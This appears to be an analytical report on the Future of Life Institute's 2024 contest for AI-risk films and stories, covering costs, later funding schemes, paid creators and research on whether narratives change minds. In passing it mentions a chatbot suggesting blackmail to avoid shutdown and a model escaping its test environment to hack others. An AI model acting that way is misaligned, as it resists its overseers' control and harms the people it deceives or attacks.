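Miles found a still larger error in the figures for his own work. The estimate put his costs at $1 million, but he thought he had received about $300,000. It also left out the videos he made for Computerphile, a computer science channel, which account for most of the viewing his work gets. He estimated that together these errors made him look 12 to 15 times less cost-effective than he was. Part of the gap in costs comes from a disagreement about method, because the $1 million was meant to include his unpaid time.

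These errors are too large for anyone to tell whether the contest was better or worse value than a good channel. The film's lead over advertising is a safer conclusion, since it would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of five.

FLI's entire prize pool would have paid for a little over half of one successful video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The video, made for its channel AI in Context, cost about $126,000, including staff time. Drew Spartz put the whole cost of his channel, Species, at $200,000, and Rational Animations, an animation studio, has spent about $4.4 million.

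### Would the works have existed anyway?

All these figures depend on the assumption that the contest caused the viewing. If Shepherd would have made "Writing Doom" without the contest, FLI bought only the publicity it gave the film and any improvement from working to a brief.

The clearest evidence comes from another winner, Dr Waku. In the summary that the Future of Life Institute published with his video, he wrote that Yoshua Bengio "would likely not have participated in this video without the competition". Entrants have a reason to flatter the sponsor, but the claim is specific and Bengio could easily have contradicted it. It is also plausible that a busy scientist would help with a contest entry but turn down an ordinary request from a YouTube channel. At most, this shows that the contest produced the interview. Bengio often speaks about AI risk, and might have spent the hour saying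 the same things to someone else.

The evidence for "Writing Doom" is weaker. FLI noted earlier work only for the *Lethal Intelligence Guide*, which suggests that Shepherd started her film after the contest opened, but she may not have mentioned any earlier work.

The contest's larger effect may have been on Shepherd's later work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, and FLI both funded her next film, *Seat at the Table*. In her 2026 application, Shepherd cites the 1.2 million views of "Writing Doom" as her track record. The prize seems to have turned an outsider into someone grant-makers could assess, a benefit that viewer-minutes don't measure.

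In the application, Shepherd asked for $10,000, the same as an ordinary prize in the 2024 contest, to research and write her next project until she had something concrete to pitch. Without the money, she expected to take on corporate work, which would delay the film by two or three months. A contest can't fund this early work because it pays only once the film exists.

### What FLI and others tried next

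FLI's next contest, Keep The Future Human, ran in autumn 2025 and changed several things that had gone badly for entrants or audiences in 2024. It offered five prizes of $10,000, ten of $5,000 and up to five of $2,500, so up to 20 entries could win money, compared with six in 2024. No work could take more than 20 minutes to enjoy. This limit looks like a response to the 2024 judges' repeated complaints about length, but it would also have excluded "Writing Doom".

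Entrants could submit a distribution plan identifying their audience and how the work would reach it. A strong plan raised the entry's score and could earn an extra $500 or more for promotion. In 2024 FLI had asked only whether a work could spread. FLI also gave a $30 voucher for each new entrant someone referred. This encouraged people to recruit competitors, which makes sense for a sponsor that wants more attempts at an uncertain problem.

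The judging became less independent. The 2024 panel included only one FLI employee, but in the later contest Anthony Aguirre and his FLI colleagues judged entries that had to promote an essay he had written. FLI planned to announce the results in mid-December 2025, but its contest page lists no winners or audience figures, so it isn't clear whether the new rules produced better work or larger audiences.

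Existential Hope, the programme that the 2024 judge Beatrice Erkers directed, went further in its 2026 Meme Prize. It offered $10,000 for one short, shareable piece about a realistic and hopeful future, and entrants had to post their work publicly before judging. FLI's 2024 rules kept every entry private until the results, so judges had to imagine how the public would respond, while Meme Prize judges can see the response. Public posting also lets losing entries reach people, and a meme takes much less time to make than an animated film.

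Public posting gives an advantage to people who already have an audience. Existential Hope banned paid promotion and told entrants it would judge whether people would share the work "regardless of follower count". The organisers pick the finalists, and the community of their parent organisation, the Foresight Institute, votes for the winner, so the voters are not a random sample of the public.

FLI has meanwhile moved towards grants. Its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which started in 2025, funds creators to make videos, podcasts and newsletters about AI risk. FLI looks for people who already have a following, especially those who will cover the subject regularly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the programme had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on it. Spending at that rate would use up the contest's prize pool in three weeks.

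The accelerator suits a funder that wants steady output and a known audience. FLI is less likely to find someone like Shepherd this way, since it has to choose from proposals and existing channels. Applicants, though, risk only the time it takes to fill in a form.

The Frame Fellowship, which Chen co-founded, funds people more than works. It chose 11 content creators from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026, with funding, studio space and advice from established YouTubers, including Miles and Spartz. By its own estimate, the fellows made more than 260 pieces that drew over 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. The total is nearly six times the views of "Writing Doom", but a view of a 30-second clip isn't equivalent to a view of a 27-minute film, and the comparison can't be adjusted without the lengths of the fellows' pieces. Some fellows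 also had audiences before they arrived and would have posted something during those weeks anyway.

### The argument over paid creators

The press took an interest once funders began paying people with large followings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 article described groups that were "recruiting content creators to warn the masses", and reported that Frame's fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. Opponents of AI regulation already called such efforts the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, blamed for the public's dislike of the technology. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and civil rights in AI, complained instead that money going to both camps had polarised the field and drawn policymakers' attention away from harm to people's rights.

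The funders replied mainly that they were reaching people who would otherwise hear nothing. Andrea Miotti, head of the British campaign group ControlAI, spoke of a "massive awareness gap". ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. Ben Cumming of FLI noted that people ranging from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders had endorsed a shared set of AI policies.

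Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he wanted to show his viewers a variety of opinions and that he himself leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. This suggests that paying creators doesn't always secure their agreement. But viewers still can't tell what a creator would have said without the sponsorship, so disclosure matters. FLI requires disclosure from everyone the accelerator funds, which is stricter than the published rules of its 2024 contest.

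Creators who depend on views are also tempted to sensationalize, largely regardless of who pays them. Spartz told an audience of fellows about a video on an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he could justify from a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Changing that word added several times as many viewer-minutes as FLI is known to have got from "Writing Doom".

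## Whether films, stories and games about AI risk change minds

A view count measures attention but doesn't show whether viewers understood the argument, came to believe it or did anything afterwards. One of these often happens without the others. A viewer can follow every step of "Writing Doom" and still think it's nonsense, or come away worried but unable to say why.

FLI advised entrants to test a prototype on their audience, but neither FLI nor any of the winners seems to have published the results of such a test. For "Writing Doom", the only public evidence besides the view count is admiring comments and the anecdotes Shepherd says she relies on. When she released *Seat at the Table* in 2026, she asked forum readers to show it to people who ought to understand AI better and to report back. Friends tend to be polite about a film someone shows them, so she can probably learn more from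 these reports about which scenes confuse people than about how many minds the film changes.

### Experiments on AI-risk messages

The closest evidence comes from tests of other material, mostly text and talk. The newest is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August, separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. One order of argument worked with every group. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to catastrophe. The characters in "Writing Doom" also start with present-day problems, but Max quickly dismisses them.

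A dial shows whether a message appeals to people, not whether they believe it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs before and after reading. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. They also gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, to check that a single sitting could shift views at all.

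The 97 readers in the "Doomsday" group came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was about 147,000, meaning that the data were that many times more likely if views had shifted than if they hadn't. This measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The result was inconclusive for readers' views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the contest's thesis. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, so their result applies to people who were paid $16.50 and read carefully.

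In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why superintelligence threatens everyone, and Greg Kestin then put objections to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

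This fits FLI's decision to aim at newcomers, but the evidence is weak. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and arrived with a median estimate of about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and one of them gave the talk.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and had them pick the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier polling had suggested similar results.

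A forced choice can only rank messages, so a message about extinction might still affect someone who sees it alone. The format is also poorly suited to an argument that takes Shepherd 27 minutes to make. One message that used storytelling ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") performed so badly that it lowered the average for its theme, but a single sentence has little room to develop a story.

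Campaigners have run tests of this kind for a few years. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, showed people media about AI risk and then surveyed them. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot in which 79% of respondents said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with educational material, but asking people whether something has made them more concerned tends to encourage them to say yes.

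### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that this kind of communication draws so much attention to extinction that people stop thinking about biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

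In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance. Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines, all on one topic: AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The last experiment took place in June 2024, two weeks after FLI opened its contest.

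The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third). Concern about present harms did not fall, and in the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18.

The result most favourable to the critics came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

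So the critics are probably wrong about the public, at least when it comes to headlines. But the experiments don't settle Merve Hickok's complaint, which was about policymakers. A legislature that spends a month on one danger has less time for another, even if survey respondents can rate both higher at once. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

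### What a story can do

None of these researchers tested fiction, so the best guide to the possible effect of "Writing Doom" is research on stories about other subjects. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on film, television and radio drama, with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who got no message or an unrelated one, the audience's beliefs moved 0.32 standard deviations in the story's direction, their attitudes 0.28 and their behaviour 0.21. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would put the average viewer at about the 62nd percentile of people who hadn't watched.

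In an older analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, and 0.19 for attitudes. Once converted, these are about the same size as the newer figures. They also found a correlation of 0.23 for behaviour, but from only five studies.

These averages probably overstate the effect of a film on YouTube. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories, where people have agreed to sit and watch, but only 0.11 in field experiments, with a margin of error that included zero. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports an overall correlation of just 0.063. The effect was significant for audio and video but not for print, which is discouraging for a short story such as *Beyond Control*. Rahmani and colleagues excluded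 comics and games, so their results don't cover *ZARA MARS* or *Ctrl+Cmd*.

It is also unclear whether stories persuade better than plain argument. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in the 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message carrying the same information. They suggest the main advantage of stories may be that more people, and different people, choose to watch them. If so, Shepherd's achievement was getting over a million views for an argument that few of those viewers would have read as an essay.

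### The Day After Tomorrow

The closest well-studied parallel is *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 blockbuster in which global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on an ice age. Climate opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before the film's release and again three weeks after it. In his account of the study, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, he recalls that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. But the original article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), distinguishes concern from active worry, which was lower in both groups. This difference may explain why people tell pollsters that an issue concerns them but put it near the bottom when asked to rank issues.

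People chose whether to buy a ticket, so some of the gap may have existed before they saw the film. Leiserowitz controlled for demographics and politics, which helps but can't rule this out. To address the problem, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned the same 301 people before and after screenings in Norwich, England. Only 5% had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. A Hollywood film can reach people who don't care about its subject, but someone who clicks on a YouTube film about superintelligence is usually already interested in it.

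The Norwich audience became slightly more concerned about climate change (from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale). They also thought it less likely that they would experience it in their lifetimes (from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale). Many regarded what they saw as science fiction, and one man asked "How can you freeze the world in a day?" in a later focus group.

The split between concern and likelihood is similar to FLI's 2022 warning about possibility and probability, and it supports FLI's 2024 insistence on plausibility. Shepherd avoids the problem fairly neatly by having her characters talk about the catastrophe for half an hour rather than showing it.

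The effects faded. When Lowe and colleagues spoke to 11 of the filmgoers a month later, the urge to act had weakened, and one said that concern would "fade away until the next thing triggers it". Leiserowitz ran a third national survey after four months to look for lasting effects, but his account gives no figures from it. He and a colleague found that traffic to websites about global warming rose for only about a month around the release.

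Similarly, purchases of carbon offsets rose by 50% in areas where cinemas showed Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, but the difference had almost gone a year later, according to Skeptical Science, a website about climate science. Across the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled, effects measured after a delay were nearly as large as immediate ones (0.20 against 0.27). But studies that follow the same audience over time almost always show a decline.

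### From watching to acting

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Michaël Trazzi (2025) argues that funders who want people to act should count successful requests per view rather than viewer-minutes. His main example is a May 2025 video from the channel Siliconversations, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which asked viewers to email their political representatives with a tool that ControlAI had built. Trazzi reports that at most 80,000 views produced more than 2,000 emails, or at least 2.5 per hundred views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views, but he believes, from talking to both, that it produced many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only 0.14 per hundred views.

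Siliconversations spent the whole video asking viewers to do one small thing they could finish at once, whereas no viewer could alone bring about the remedies raised at the end of "Writing Doom". People who clicked on the Siliconversations video were also already somewhat willing to act, because its title offered a 17-second trick. Shepherd couldn't have reached 2.5% just by adding a link to the end of "Writing Doom". It isn't known whether the emails changed any representative's mind.

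Marcus Abramovitch had defended counting minutes by arguing that very short videos rarely lead people to act, and that longer works are more likely to move them. The Siliconversations case suggests that a clear request can matter more than length, though it is only one case.

Trazzi's proposed formula multiplies views by the three quality weights that Abramovitch and Austin Chen used, by successful requests per view, and by weights for neglectedness and originality. A work with no request to viewers therefore scores zero, however original it is. Yet Trazzi strongly recommends funding Shepherd, arguing that an original screenplay will change a viewer's mind more than another video about a scenario they already know.

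He partly concedes the point. A film may be the first step towards a career change that takes years, so he suggests comparing works only with others that serve the same purpose. He also says he needed an interview, an essay and several videos to grasp a single scenario, *AI 2027*. If other people learn this way, some of those who sent emails had already been persuaded by something else, and counting emails misses the effect of that earlier work.

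### Whether fear puts people off

Shepherd worries that stories as "doomy" as hers leave people demotivated. Early drafts of *Seat at the Table* concentrated on the risks, and she was stuck until she added some wonder at the technology. In the finished film, a girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its flagship system, Liam, whom she imagines as a polite, clever child. Shepherd says visions of a wonderful future do almost nothing for her, and she wants her next project to make prevention exciting.

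After seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*, 44% of the Norwich filmgoers meant to do more than they already did, and only 4% said there was no point in doing anything. But 15% wanted to act and didn't know enough about how, and one viewer complained that the film "kind of finished without telling you what you could actually do". Fewer than 3% planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government. Lowe and colleagues also cite research in which shocking images raised people's concern but lowered their confidence that they could do anything about it.

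Trippenbach and colleagues are more pessimistic about appeals to fear. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death and so dismiss a message about extinction soon after noticing it. Their own results don't fit this argument well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about mass death, did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children also did well, and people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

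They also suggest that people engage with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which fits better. They credit *The Day After*, a frightening 1983 television film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public, and point out that many of its viewers remembered bombed cities. The filmgoers in Norwich had hope but lacked ideas about what they could do about the danger. On this evidence, Shepherd's plan to dramatise prevention looks more promising than simply adopting a more cheerful tone, as the contest judges sometimes seemed to want.

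### Why nobody can credit the contest with a change in opinion

If polls showed more worry about superintelligence in 2026 than in 2024, "Writing Doom" would probably explain very little of the rise. About 10% of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. If it caused the whole 11-point gap in concern between people who had seen it and people who hadn't, it raised national concern by about 1.1 points, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect easily. If every one of the 1.2 million views of "Writing Doom" came from a different American, that film reached about 0.35% of the country, and an equally strong effect on its viewers would have moved national opinion by about 0.04 points.

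Others were also trying to change opinion, with far more money than the contest had. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously before advocates turned to social video. ControlAI's two biggest paid collaborations drew nearly three times as many views as "Writing Doom".

News events may have mattered more than any campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through FLI's pause letter and the other famous warnings of 2023. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If such a famous letter had so little visible effect on searches, the contest's six prizewinning works would be unlikely to show up in the data.

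An experiment could isolate the effect of "Writing Doom" by showing it to a random half of the participants and an unrelated film to the rest, then testing what both groups understood and believed. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50. At that rate, 800 people would cost $13,200, less than the grand prize. A sample that size would be enough to detect a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, but checking whether the shift lasted would mean paying them again a month later.
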